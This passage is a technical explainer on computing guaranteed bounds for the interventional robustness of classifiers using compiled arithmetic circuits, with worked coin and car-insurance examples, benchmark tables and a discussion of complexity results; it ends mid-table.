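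Theorem 1 limits how much the constructions raise the treewidth. If the original network has treewidth w, converting MAP to IntRob gives a treewidth of at most w + 2, and converting IntRob to MAP gives at most 2w. The second bound requires w to be at least 2. A single cause with a single effect has a treewidth of 1, but the construction links a selector and its three inputs to each other, which raises the treewidth to 3. Since a low treewidth stays low, MAP methods that rely on it also work for IntRob.

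Low treewidth helps less with MAP than with computing a single probability. The usual method has to sum out the other variables before it maximises over the queried ones, which restricts the order in which variables can be removed. Park and Darwiche measured the effect on 100 random networks of 100 variables each. The widths ranged from 11 to 18 without the restriction, and from 22 to 34 with it when 25 variables were queried. The largest of these widths were far beyond what computers could then handle.

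### When an exact answer is feasible

The exact worst case is easiest to find when only one mechanism may change, or when the changeable tables have few rows. Twenty rows with two possible values each allow about a million deterministic interventions, and a computer can check them all if the treewidth is low enough to make each check fast.

With more rows, low treewidth does not guarantee that the worst case is easy to find. De Campos proves that MAP is NP-hard even when every variable has two values and the treewidth is 2. But de Campos also shows that a fast algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the maximum if both the treewidth and the number of values per variable stay below fixed limits. The second construction extends this result to IntRob.

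Algorithms from research on decision-making could also find the worst case. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) shows how to choose a rule for each of several decisions, when whoever makes one decision may not know what the others knew. Each rule is a deterministic table, so IntRob is the same problem for an adversary who scores 1 when the bad event happens and 0 otherwise. The paper's algorithm discards partial strategies that cannot lead to the best result, and it found exact solutions to random problems with up to 150 variables and 10^64 strategies. The insurance test has far fewer interventions, 10^36, but an algorithm that solves random problems may not solve this one. The problem is easier if each decision takes into account everything known at the earlier ones, because the solver can then work backwards from the last decision. Adding an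 arrow from the driving class to car choice would make this true of the insurance example.

The shape of the network can also make the worst case easier to find. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) points to fast algorithms for credal networks in which every variable has two values and the links form no loops. IntRob problems are a special case of credal networks, but classifiers rarely meet the second condition. The prediction has an arrow from every input, so any two inputs that share a cause form a loop.

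### Why bounds are the practical aim

No known method solves IntRob exactly on large networks in general, and a fast one would contradict the widely held belief that NP problems have no fast general solution. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that counts the assignments satisfying a logical formula in less than exponential time, together with a computer-checked proof. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, confirms that the checked statement expresses the intended result, with a weaker bound that is still less than exponential. The result refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many more precise estimates of difficulty, but the NP^PP-completeness of MAP and IntRob never depended on that hypothesis. The algorithm doesn't help in practice either, because Szeider calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071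 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

Wang and colleagues therefore compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on IntRob instead of its exact value. Unless NP-complete problems have fast solutions, any fast bounding method will give uninformative bounds of 0 and 1 on some networks. This can be shown by turning a logical formula into a network. Each variable in the formula becomes a changeable variable without causes, and further variables evaluate the formula one operation at a time. The highest probability that the formula comes out true is then 1 if some assignment satisfies it and 0 if none does. A fast method whose bounds were always less than 1 apart would distinguish these two cases, and so would solve an NP-complete problem.

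## Combining classifier and causal model in one circuit

Wang and colleagues compute their bounds on an arithmetic circuit, a graph of additions and multiplications that represents a probability distribution. The circuit has to cover both the classifier and its environment, because the probability of an error depends on both. In the insurance example, the decision function settles which drivers get a low premium, while the causal model gives the share of drivers of each kind and their risk of an accident. If 1 stands for "accident" and 0 for "no accident", the probability of a false negative is

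p(Ŷ = 0, Y = 1) = the sum of P(x, Y = 1) over all inputs x for which F(x) = 0.

A joint circuit can be far smaller than a table of all input combinations because it does a calculation shared by many combinations only once. An analyst could instead keep the classifier and causal model separate and work through the inputs one combination at a time, but 16 two-valued inputs have 65,536 combinations, and the work starts again for every intervention. The prediction's table in the augmented network also has a row for each combination.

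### Turning both parts into logical clauses

The first step is to write the decision function as a Boolean circuit, a graph of AND, OR and NOT gates that work on true-or-false values. The insurer's rule already has this form:

low premium = class taken AND ((under 25 AND budget car) OR (over 25 AND luxury car)).

A program has to find the circuit for a learned classifier. Wang and colleagues cite methods that do this for Bayesian network classifiers, random forests and binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals take only two values. An input with more than two possible values becomes a set of true-or-false indicators, one for each value.

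The next step breaks the circuit into clauses, each of which requires at least one of several conditions to hold. A standard method, the Tseitin transformation, adds a variable for each gate and a few clauses that tie the variable to the gate's inputs. If T stands for the output of the gate "A AND B", the clauses are:

- not T, or A
- not T, or B
- T, or not A, or not B.

The list of clauses therefore grows with the number of gates and not with the number of input combinations.

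The causal Bayesian network is also turned into clauses. Some require each variable to take exactly one value. Others switch on a table entry when it applies. For example, if a driver is cautious and takes the class, the entry 0.8 must be on. Each way of satisfying all these clauses gives one term of the network polynomial, made up of a combination of variable values and the table entries that multiply to its probability.

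Wang and colleagues join the classifier and the causal model by putting both sets of clauses in one list. The two sets share only the indicator variables for the inputs. Every solution of the joint list describes a possible case, and the classifier's clauses force the prediction in that case to be F(x).

### A circuit for two coins

A program called C2D compiles the list into a logical circuit of AND and OR gates that reuses intermediate results as much as possible. Replacing each AND with a multiplication and each OR with an addition gives the arithmetic circuit. Its leaves are the table entries and the indicators λ, the 0-or-1 switches that select an event.

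Take the two coins again, with X causing Y and the rule "predict whatever X shows". At the top of the circuit is an addition with one branch for each value of X. Each branch multiplies the indicator for that value, its probability, the indicator for the matching prediction, and a smaller addition over the values of Y. With H for heads and T for tails, the circuit is

λ(X=H) × 0.5 × λ(Ŷ=H) × [0.9 × λ(Y=H) + 0.1 × λ(Y=T)]

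\+ λ(X=T) × 0.5 × λ(Ŷ=T) × [0.1 × λ(Y=H) + 0.9 × λ(Y=T)].

Suppose we want the probability of a false positive, where the prediction is heads but Y shows tails. We set the indicators for Ŷ=T and Y=H to 0, because the event rules those values out, and set the rest to 1. The first branch gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the second gives 0, so the answer is 0.05. If someone loads X to always land heads, we replace the two values of 0.5 with 1 and 0, and the same circuit gives 0.1. Wang and colleagues prove that this works for every parametric intervention, so the analyst doesn't have to recompile the circuit when a table changes.

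Researchers measure a circuit's size by its number of edges, the links between its nodes, because the time for one evaluation is proportional to that number. The coin circuit has 22 edges. Sharing saves little here, but it saves much more when one two-valued cause has 20 two-valued effects. The network polynomial then has 2^21 terms, about two million, while a circuit that branches on the cause and handles each effect separately needs 286 edges.

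### Decomposability, smoothness and determinism

Only some graphs of additions and multiplications can be used in this way. *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* (Darwiche, 2022) distinguishes circuits that can only look up the probability of a complete combination of values from those that can also add probabilities correctly.

The coins show the difference. Suppose we multiply the whole table for X by the whole table for Y given X:

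[0.5 × λ(X=H) + 0.5 × λ(X=T)] × [0.9 × λ(X=H)λ(Y=H) + 0.1 × λ(X=H)λ(Y=T) + 0.1 × λ(X=T)λ(Y=H) + 0.9 × λ(X=T)λ(Y=T)].

For two heads this gives 0.45, which is right. But with every indicator set to 1 it gives 1 × 2 = 2, when the total probability should be 1. The product multiplies the probability of heads for X by table rows that apply only when X shows tails. Decomposability prevents this by requiring that the factors of a product share no variables, which makes it possible to sum over each factor separately.

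Smoothness requires all branches of an addition to mention the same variables, so that no branch leaves out combinations. When a circuit is used to count solutions, for example, a branch that omits a two-valued variable counts only half the solutions it should. A circuit that is both decomposable and smooth gives the probability of any event in a single pass from the leaves to the top.

Determinism requires that, once every variable has a value, at most one branch of each addition is above zero. Each combination of values then has its own part of the circuit, so replacing additions with maxima finds the most probable combination. In one of Darwiche's examples, a circuit without determinism splits a combination with the value 78 into 15 and 63, and taking the maximum wrongly gives 63. Some earlier researchers made this mistake with a popular type of circuit that lacks determinism.

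Determinism also guarantees that a circuit exists whose only constants are the network's table entries. This matters for interventions, because an analyst must find a table's entries in the circuit to change them. However, dropping determinism can make a circuit exponentially smaller.

### Why the circuit must branch on causes first

The algorithm for the upper bound replaces an addition with a maximum wherever the circuit branches on a variable whose mechanism may change. Each maximum represents an adversary's choice of value for that variable, which may differ for each row of the variable's table. The circuit must therefore branch on the variable's direct causes before the variable itself, so that each row can have its own maximum.

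Suppose the mechanism for Y may change and the bad event is a wrong prediction. The true worst-case probability is 1, because the adversary can always set Y to the opposite of X. A circuit that branches on X first computes this correctly. When X is heads, the adversary chooses tails for Y, which contributes 0.5 × 1, and when X is tails, the adversary chooses heads, which contributes another 0.5. If the circuit branched on Y first, the adversary would have to choose one value of Y for both values of X. Either choice makes the prediction wrong half the time, so the calculation would give 0.5, which is too low to be a valid upper bound on the probability of error.

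MAP needs the opposite order. Its answer must be a single assignment that does not depend on the variables being summed out, so Darwiche requires the circuit to branch on the queried variables first. One pass through a circuit with that order solves MAP exactly, but MAP remains hard because the circuit may be exponentially large.

For structural interventions, the circuit must also branch on any new direct causes before the variable they affect. For example, if it branches on age before the driving class, the maximum can fall on a different value of the class for each age, even though the original table for the class has no rows for age. The analyst can therefore get a bound for a changed graph from a circuit compiled for the original one.

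Wang and colleagues enforce these rules through the order in which the compiler eliminates variables. It eliminates gate variables first, so that the finished circuit branches only on facts about the case and the prediction. It then eliminates effects before their causes, because variables eliminated later end up higher in the circuit. Within these limits, they use a rule of thumb to choose the variable that takes the least computation to eliminate at each step. When possible, they put effects before causes for every variable in the network, which they call a topological ordering, so that the same circuit works for any choice of changeable mechanisms.

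Interventions also rule out a common way for compilers to make circuits smaller, which is to merge table entries that happen to be equal and drop those that are zero. An intervention can make equal entries differ or turn a zero into a one, so the tables it can change need to keep every entry. Wang and colleagues could have used the shortcut for tables that would never change, but for simplicity they didn't use it at all.

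### How large the circuits become

With n variables in the joint list and treewidth w, compilation takes time and space of at most about n × w × 2^w. Wang and colleagues bound the joint treewidth using the treewidths of the two parts. If the causal network's clauses have treewidth w₁, the classifier's clauses have treewidth w₂, and k is the number of indicators for input values, then

joint treewidth ≤ max(w₁, w₂, min(w₁, w₂) + k).

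The limit includes k because the two sets of clauses share only the input indicators. We can eliminate the other variables of one part first, and each of them gains at most k extra neighbours. For example, with treewidths of 10 and 15 and 12 two-valued inputs, k is 24 (two indicators per input) and the limit is 34.

In tests on five standard networks, the circuits were much smaller than the formula's upper bound. For the insurance network without an ordering constraint, the circuit had 167,121 edges, although the width was 24 and 2^24 is about 17 million.

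| Network | Inputs to the classifier | Edges without ordering (time) | Edges with ordering (time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| insurance (car insurance) | 3 | 167,121 (0.5 s) | 794,267 (4 s) |
| child (illness in newborns) | 8 | 234,914 (0.7 s) | 1,004,786 (1 s) |
| win95pts (printer faults) | 16 | 1,210,072 (3 s) | 52,266,950 (77 s) |
| hepar2 (liver disease) | 12 | 8,096,874 (49 s) | 123,108,407 (73 s) |
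| andes (physics tutoring) | 12 | 24,787,127 (272 s) | 60,865,146 (778 s), partial ordering only |

The ordering constraint made the circuits between 2.5 and 43 times larger. For andes, a full ordering took too much computation, so Wang and colleagues constrained only the variables in the chosen intervention sets. An analyst studying changes to other mechanisms might have to compile a new circuit. Also allowing for structural interventions raised the insurance circuit to about 1.27 million edges but barely enlarged the hepar2 circuit.

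Adding a classifier with 16 inputs to the win95pts network makes the circuit about 68 times larger than the 17,682 edges the network needs alone. (The paper states a factor of about 400, but the sizes it lists give 68.) This increase is still far smaller than the 65,536 combinations of inputs might suggest. The insurance network alone needs 362,983 edges, and adding the classifier cut the circuit's size by more than half. Wang and colleagues attribute this reduction to luck in the choice of elimination order.

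### What this means for large neural networks

All five classifiers in these tests were Bayesian network classifiers with at most 16 inputs, and two were of the simple type called naive Bayes. The tests therefore do not show that the method works for neural networks. Binarized neural networks fit the method in principle, but Wang and colleagues did not compile one.

Large networks seem out of reach of the current method. Even a small black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and 1,568 indicators, too many for the treewidth formula to give a useful limit. This does not prove that compilation would fail, because the formula gives only an upper limit and the real circuits fell far below it. But the analyst would also need a causal model with a probability table for every pixel, and most large networks are not binarized.

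One way around this is to leave the neural network outside the circuit. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) uses a neural network to recognise attributes of an image, such as an object's colour, and a circuit compiled from a causal graph to relate those attributes to the image's class. When an expert corrects one attribute, the circuit updates the probabilities of the others that depend on it. On five datasets, this method made better use of corrections than five other models when the test images differed from the training images.

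The combined prediction is an approximation, because the exact one would require knowing how the intervention changes the image. Chen and Zhao compute the effect of a given correction but do not search for the worst intervention. Someone could apply the 2021 method to the part of such a system that comes after the attributes, but the guarantee would depend on a model of how often the neural network predicts the attributes incorrectly, including after the environment has changed.

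### Later circuits for causal questions

Most later work on causal circuits also computes the effect of an intervention chosen in advance. The exception is Wijk and colleagues, who use circuits to bound a worst case in their work on credal sets. The other researchers mainly try to answer causal questions faster or with less knowledge of the environment.

*Causal Inference Using Tractable Circuits* (Darwiche, 2022) assumes that the analyst knows the causal graph but not the mechanisms. The compiler leaves the table entries as symbols, and the analyst estimates them from data later. If a variable's causes fully determine it, the compiler can exploit this without knowing the function. For one family of graphs, treewidth grows without limit while the circuit grows only in proportion to the number of variables. A classifier's inputs fully determine its prediction, so the technique might also shrink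 joint circuits if it can respect the branching order.

Sometimes the analyst has only data and a formula for the effect of an intervention. The best-known formula, back-door adjustment, averages over variables Z that account for the common causes of X and Y:

P(y | do(x)) = the sum of P(z) × P(y | x, z) over all values z.

In the insurance example, 5.9% of drivers who took the driving class have an accident. If everyone took it, the expected rate would be 12.3%, after adjusting for attitude to risk. The observed rate is lower because most drivers who take the class now are cautious.

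Wang and Kwiatkowska prove in *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (2023) that this calculation can be as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, even if the circuit is decomposable, smooth and deterministic. The calculation divides by P(x, z), which a circuit can do quickly only if it stays deterministic after the other variables are summed out. Ordinary determinism does not ensure this, so they designed circuits whose branches differ in the values of X and Z.

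Tests of the design used 1,000 cases sampled from each of five networks. On the andes network, which has 202 adjustment variables, the calculation took 7.9 seconds and had an average error of 0.038, compared with 0.098 for a simple method that counts matching cases. On a small network with four adjustment variables, counting was more accurate, with an error of 0.014 compared with 0.269 for the design. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (2024) shows that such formulas can sometimes be computed under weaker conditions or with less computation.

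It is unclear how far this approach can go. The Oxford doctoral thesis *Tractable probabilistic models for causal learning and reasoning* develops circuits for analysts who know the full causal model, who have only the data distribution and a formula, or who are also unsure of the causal graph. But the limitations it reports cast doubt on whether any fully general model could answer causal questions both exactly and efficiently.

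*Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery* (Vasantakumaar, Schierenbeck and Beetz, 2026) applies the 2023 design in a simulated kitchen, where a robot carries a milk carton from a counter to a table. When a simulator rejects a plan, the circuit identifies the setting most likely to be at fault, such as where the robot stands, and recommends a better range for it. Over 5,000 rounds, this reduced failed attempts from 97 to 87 when the robot's planning model was good, and from 4,280 to 2,674 when the researchers had deliberately degraded it. The circuit looks for the change to one variable that is most likely to make the plan succeed, whereas IntRob is based on the most harmful change to several mechanisms at once.

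## Computing guaranteed upper and lower bounds

A compiled circuit gives the probability of the bad event under one intervention in a single pass. Wang and colleagues change two rules of that pass so that it gives an upper bound on the highest probability that any intervention in the set can produce. For the lower bound, they search for a harmful intervention and calculate the probability of the bad event under it.

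### The upper bound

The algorithm works from the leaves of the circuit to the top and gives each node a value:

- An indicator gets 0 if the bad event rules out its value, and 1 otherwise.
- A table entry gets 1 if it belongs to a changeable variable, and otherwise keeps its probability.
- A multiplication gets the product of the values below it.
- An addition gets the largest of the values below it if it branches on a changeable variable, and otherwise gets their sum.

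The value at the top is the upper bound.

An adversary does the most harm by filling each changeable row with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so that adding up the branches leaves only the branch whose entry is 1. The algorithm achieves the same effect with its new rules for table entries and additions, which set every entry in the row to 1 and keep only the largest branch.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two-valued variables. X is a fair coin and W is changeable. The classifier predicts 1 if at least one of X and W is 1. The label Y depends only on W. It is 0 with probability 0.2 when W = 1 and 0.6 when W = 0. The bad event is a false positive, where the prediction is 1 and Y is 0. The circuit branches on X and then on W, which gives four cases.

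| X | W | Prediction | Probability that Y = 0 | Value of the branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The largest value is 0.6 when X = 1 and 0.2 when X = 0. X itself cannot change, so the algorithm adds its two branches in the ordinary way:

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

The probability reaches 0.4 only if W is always the opposite of X. Wang and colleagues allow a structural intervention that adds an arrow from X to W, so 0.4 is the exact worst case in their example. Without that arrow, the most harmful intervention would make W always 0, giving a probability of 0.3. The bound of 0.4 would still be valid, but higher than necessary.

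In the insurance example the bound is exact without any new arrows. The circuit branches on age and attitude to risk, and then on car and driving class. For each kind of driver, the largest branch is the one in which the driver qualifies for a low premium, so the calculation is

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.126.

One pass finds the worst case without trying any of the 64 deterministic interventions. The calculation does not use the original tables for car choice and the driving class, so the insurer does not need to know them.

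The method for finding the most probable combination of values also takes maxima, but it keeps the original table entries because it must account for how rare each value is. In interventional robustness, an adversary can make a rare value certain, so its original probability is irrelevant.

### Why no intervention can exceed the bound

Theorem 2 of Wang and colleagues states that the algorithm's result is at least as high as IntRob, for both parametric and structural intervention sets. We can see why by putting the tables of any parametric intervention in the set into the circuit, evaluating the circuit in the ordinary way, and comparing this evaluation with the algorithm's node by node, starting from the leaves.

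At each leaf, the algorithm's value is at least as large as the ordinary one, since the algorithm only replaces some probabilities with 1. Multiplications and ordinary additions preserve this relation because no value in the circuit is negative. At an addition that branches on a changeable variable W, the intervention produces a weighted average of the branches, with weights from one row of W's table. The algorithm instead takes the largest branch value, which is at least as large as any weighted average. The relation therefore holds at the top of the circuit.

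The weights come from a single row only because the circuit has already branched on W's direct causes. The proof needs the ordering constraint for this step.

A structural intervention can make W depend on new causes, so W may take different values on different paths to the same node. The bound still holds, because each of those values contributes at most as much as the largest branch.

Wang and colleagues' proof is longer. It goes through the additions one at a time and shows how to adjust any intervention, without making the bad event less probable, until it takes the same branch on every route to a shared node. The shorter argument is closer to the later one by Wijk and colleagues, who describe the method as dropping a constraint. The same row of a probability table can apply at several places in a circuit, and a real intervention must fill it in the same way at each one. The algorithm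 drops this constraint and chooses separately at each place. It can still make every choice a real intervention could, so its maximum cannot be lower than the true worst case.

### One circuit for many intervention sets

The analyst can compile the circuit before specifying which mechanisms may change. That information affects only which table entries become 1 and which additions become maxima, and the algorithm makes both replacements during the pass. If the circuit branches on causes before effects throughout the network, it gives a valid bound for every choice of changeable variables.

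The hepar2 network, for example, has 70 variables, so there are about 10^21 possible choices of which mechanisms may change. Its fully ordered circuit covers all of them, and the analyst runs one pass through it for each choice they want to examine. To change the bad event, the analyst can keep the same circuit and change only the values of the indicators.

An insurer could compare mechanisms by letting only the driving class change in one pass, only car choice in another, and both in a third. Letting another variable change never lowers the bound, because a maximum replaces a weighted average at each affected addition.

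### How the bound can be too high

Suppose Z is a fair coin, W is a changeable variable with no causes, and the bad event is that W = Z. (Formally, this requires an extra variable that equals 1 when W and Z match.) An adversary who controls W but cannot see Z can only guess, so the true worst-case probability of a match is 0.5.

The ordering constraint allows the circuit to branch on either variable first, because W has no causes. If it branches on Z first, there is a separate maximum for each value of Z:

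0.5 × max(1, 0) + 0.5 × max(0, 1) = 1.

If it branches on W first, there is one maximum, and each of its branches adds up over both values of Z:

max(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

Both circuits represent the same distribution, so they give the same answers to ordinary questions about probability. Both bounds are valid, but the bound of 1 is useless because no probability can be higher than 1.

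In the circuit that branches on Z first, W's only row applies in two places. The algorithm chooses heads in one and tails in the other, and no single table for W can contain both choices. After the pass, an analyst can therefore check whether the algorithm made the same choice everywhere a given row applies. If it did so for every changeable row, the choices form a real intervention and the bound is exact. The insurance example passes this check. The row for whether risk-seeking drivers take the class applies once for drivers over 25 and once for those under 25, and in both places the largest branch is the one in which they take it.

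### What the bound measures

Wijk and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 how loose the upper bound can be. It equals the exact worst case in an enlarged network, where each variable also has an arrow from every variable the circuit branches on before it. In the example of Z and W, branching on Z first adds an arrow from Z to W. An adversary who sees Z can match it every time, so the worst case in the enlarged network is 1.

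The new arrows matter only for changeable variables, which can now depend on more information. A mechanism that cannot change keeps the same probabilities whatever values the added causes take.

To prove the theorem, Wijk and colleagues expand the circuit into a tree that branches on one variable after another. Each path through the tree records the values of all earlier variables, so choosing separately at each branching point is the same as letting each choice depend on all of those values. The original circuit is smaller because different paths share nodes. This sharing does not lower the maximum, even though it could restrict the choices. On each path, everything outside a shared node multiplies that node's branches by a common factor, so the same branch is largest on every path, although the factor may differ between paths. Two circuits that use the same variable order therefore give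 the same bound, regardless of their size.

Wijk and colleagues prove this for a more general algorithm, which also accepts probabilities known only to lie within a range. At each addition, it chooses the permitted weights that give the highest weighted sum. If the analyst knows a row exactly, only one set of weights is permitted, and the result is the ordinary sum. If the row may contain any probabilities, the algorithm puts all the weight on the largest branch, and the result is the maximum. Every row in the 2021 problem is one of these two kinds, so the two algorithms do the same calculation and the theorem applies to both. Wijk and colleagues also ran their algorithm on the earlier hepar2 problems and got the same bounds.

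If drivers can take every earlier variable into account when they choose a car, the enlarged network is the right model and the bound is the exact solution to IntRob. This does not conflict with the hardness result for IntRob, because the circuit can still be exponentially large.

### Choosing the order

Since every order gives a valid bound, an analyst can try several and keep the lowest result. Wijk and colleagues do this with 30 orders for each problem. Each new order requires a new circuit, so the search can take much more computation than the bound itself.

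The choice of order can change the verdict on a classifier. Return to the version of the insurance example in which car choice depends on attitude to risk but not on age. The true worst case is 0.0775. If the circuit branches on age before car choice, the algorithm matches cars to ages and returns 0.126, the worst case with the missing arrow added. If it branches on attitude to risk, then car and class, and only then on age, it returns

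0.3 × max(0.5 × 0.40, 0.5 × 0.30) + 0.7 × max(0.5 × 0.01, 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.0775.

With a threshold of 0.1, the second circuit proves that the rule is robust and the first does not.

Theorem 3 assumes that the circuit branches on causes before effects throughout the network. The 2021 algorithm requires this only for the changeable variables, so its bound can be looser than the theorem suggests. In the two-coin example, suppose X is changeable, X causes Y, and the rule is "predict whatever X shows". The highest probability of error is 0.1. A circuit that branches on Y first satisfies the weaker requirement, because X has no causes. For each side Y can show, the algorithm then chooses the opposite side for X, as if X could respond to its own effect. Each of these two errors contributes 0.1, for a total of 0.2. For the probability of a correct prediction, the same circuit would give an upper bound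 of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, which is valid but uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

This may explain why Wang and colleagues found that full orderings tend to produce better bounds. There are exceptions, so searching only full orderings cannot always make the bound equal the true worst case. Suppose that A shows the same side as a fair coin Z in 90% of tosses, that W can respond to A but not to Z, and that the bad event is again W = Z. The true worst case is 0.9, when W copies A. Every full ordering puts Z before A and A before W, so W can respond to Z and the bound is 1. A circuit that branches on A, then W, then Z satisfies only the weaker requirement, but its bound is exactly 0.9.

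### The lower bound

IntRob is the maximum of p(e) over all the interventions in the set, so computing p(e) under any one of them gives a valid lower bound. Finding an intervention that gives a high lower bound is harder.

Wang and colleagues' second algorithm starts from the original tables and updates the changeable ones one row at a time. For each row, it finds the value that makes the bad event most probable while everything else stays fixed, then sets that value's entry to 1 and the rest of the row to 0. It repeats this for all the rows until a full round no longer raises the bad event's probability.

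The table shows the first round for the insurance example.

| Row | Choice | Probability of the bad event |
|---|---|---|
| Original tables | – | 0.0192 |
| Car, risk-seeking drivers over 25 | Luxury | 0.0228 |
| Car, cautious drivers over 25 | Luxury | 0.0248 |
| Car, risk-seeking drivers under 25 | Budget | 0.0266 |
| Car, cautious drivers under 25 | Budget | 0.0378 |
| Class, risk-seeking drivers | Taken | 0.1218 |
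| Class, cautious drivers | Taken | 0.1260 |

The second round changes nothing, so the lower bound is 0.126. The upper bound is also 0.126, so this is the exact worst case. An insurer that only wanted to compare the rule with a threshold of 0.1 could have stopped one step earlier, at 0.1218.

Each step is an ordinary calculation on the circuit, with no maxima, so the search does not need the ordering constraint. The search must end because every round except the last makes the bad event more probable and there are finitely many deterministic interventions. The published version of the paper describes the search only for parametric interventions, but the search also works for structural interventions if the analyst has fixed the new causes.

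When the search stops, no change to a single row can make the bad event more probable, but changing several rows together might. In the earlier example, the bad event always happens when two variables both equal 1, happens half the time when both equal 0, and never happens otherwise. If both variables start at 0, the search stops immediately with a lower bound of 0.5, although the true worst case is 1. The result depends on the starting tables. If the search changes the first variable first and the second equals 1 more than a third of the time, it sets the first variable to 1 and then finds the worst case. If the second variable equals 1 less often than that, the search ends at 0.5.

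Wang and colleagues describe the search as a game. Each changeable row is a player that chooses a value, and all players receive the same payoff, p(e). A result that no single row can improve is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing its choice alone. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-player game with a shared payoff and two equilibria, only one of which is sensible. The other is an equilibrium because neither player can gain unless both change their choices.

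The same thing happens when a bad event requires two changeable variables to equal 1 and both start at 0. Changing either one alone leaves the probability at 0. As Wang and colleagues wrote the algorithm, it does not begin a round if the bad event is impossible under the original tables, so it returns a lower bound of 0. Game theorists exclude equilibria of this kind by assuming that every player occasionally makes a mistake. The equivalent for the search is to start from tables without zeros. If each variable already equals 1 occasionally, raising either probability makes the bad event more likely, and the search reaches the true worst case of 1. This does not always help, because in the example with the lower bound of 0.5, rare mistakes by one player do not give the other a reason to change.

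An analyst can also run the search from several starting points and keep the highest result. Wijk and colleagues take their starting point from the upper bound. Where the upper-bound algorithm filled in the same row differently in different places, they pick one of its choices, which produces a real intervention. They then try changing these choices one at a time and keep any change that makes the bad event more probable. The search stops if it reaches the upper bound, since no further improvement is possible, but it too can get stuck at a local optimum.

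### PPAD or PLS?

In their analysis of the search, Wang and colleagues write that the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium is in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. Computer scientists know PPAD mainly for equilibria in which players may randomise, but the algorithm looks for a pure equilibrium, in which every row makes a definite choice.

Researchers usually place pure equilibria of such games in a different class, PLS (polynomial local search). A problem in PLS asks for a solution that no small change can improve, and a computer must be able to quickly evaluate any solution and check the small changes to it. Games with a shared payoff are a kind of potential game. When one player in a potential game changes their choice, a single function of everybody's choices changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Anagnostides and colleagues report that finding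 a pure equilibrium of a potential game is PLS-complete, while finding an approximate equilibrium with randomisation is complete for the overlap of PLS and PPAD. Their own results cover games whose payoffs come from arithmetic circuits, which is close to the setting here.

The reference to PPAD is therefore correct for approximate randomised equilibria but does not describe the search that Wang and colleagues carry out. A randomised equilibrium could also make a worse lower bound. In the example with the lower bound of 0.5, there is a third equilibrium in which each variable equals 1 a third of the time. The probability of the bad event is then only

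1/3 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 1/3.

*Avoiding the Worst* (2026) reports that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete even when each player has only two possible moves. Players have two moves when all changeable variables have two values, but a result about potential games in general does not show that the games arising from IntRob are equally hard. A short construction shows that they are. Given a set of points with weighted links between them, each point becomes a changeable variable with two values and no causes. Another variable picks a link at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the bad event is that the link's two ends have different values. The values divide the points into two groups, and the probability of the bad event is the share of the total weight on links between the groups. Finding a division that cannot be improved by moving a single point is local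 max-cut, a standard PLS-complete problem, and the circuit for this network is small.

Step-by-step improvement can take exponentially many steps on PLS-complete problems, as *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) explains. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this exponential worst case but report running times far below it. The guarantee holds even if the search is slow, because the analyst can stop at any point and use the current intervention as a witness.

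### Comparing the bounds with a threshold

Let L and U be the lower and upper bounds on IntRob. If the event is, for example, "the prediction is wrong", then the lowest accuracy lies between 1 − U and 1 − L. An analyst's conclusion about a threshold ε depends on whether ε is below L, between L and U, or above U.

| Position of the threshold | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| ε is below L | The classifier is not robust, and the search has found an intervention that proves it |
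| ε is at least L but below U | The bounds do not settle the question |
| ε is at or above U | The classifier is robust to every intervention in the set |

Both firm conclusions assume that the causal model is right. A verdict of "not robust" comes with an example of what could go wrong, which the analyst can inspect and perhaps reject as unrealistic.

When the threshold falls between the bounds, the analyst cannot tell from their values which bound is far from the true worst case. The example of Z and W, in a circuit that branches on Z first, and the example in which the search gets stuck both give a lower bound of 0.5 and an upper bound of 1. The true worst case is 0.5 in the first example and 1 in the second, so with a threshold of 0.7, only the first classifier would be robust.

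The analyst can then try another order to lower the upper bound, or another starting point to raise the lower one. If the changeable tables have few rows, checking every deterministic intervention finds the exact worst case. Examining the choices that produce the upper bound can also help. In the version of the insurance example without an arrow from age to car choice, the bounds are 0.0775 and 0.126 when the circuit branches on age first, and the threshold of 0.1 lies between them. The algorithm reaches 0.126 by assigning luxury cars to drivers over 25 and budget cars to those under 25. If the insurer thinks drivers might respond to the rule this way, it should add the arrow, and 0.126 becomes the true worst case.

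## What the bounds have shown

Wang and colleagues tried their two algorithms on five standard networks and used one network, a detailed model of car insurance, as a case study. A year later, two of the three researchers helped apply the software to a published model of cancer patients.

### The insurer's classifier

In the case study, an insurer uses a driver's age, driving history and car model to predict whether the medical costs of a claim will be above or below 1,000. It fits a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the inputs as independent once the label is known. The insurer worries most about false negatives, where the predicted cost is low but the actual cost is high, because they lead to large payouts. False negatives make up 2.5% of cases in the original network.

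Three mechanisms may change. Drivers may hide past accidents, choose a different car, or alter the car's cushioning (how well the interior protects the people inside). Because the interventions are structural, each mechanism can also come to depend on facts that did not affect it before. The table gives the upper bounds on false negatives and on high-cost cases of any kind.

| Mechanisms that may change | False negatives | High-cost cases |
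|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 7.2% |
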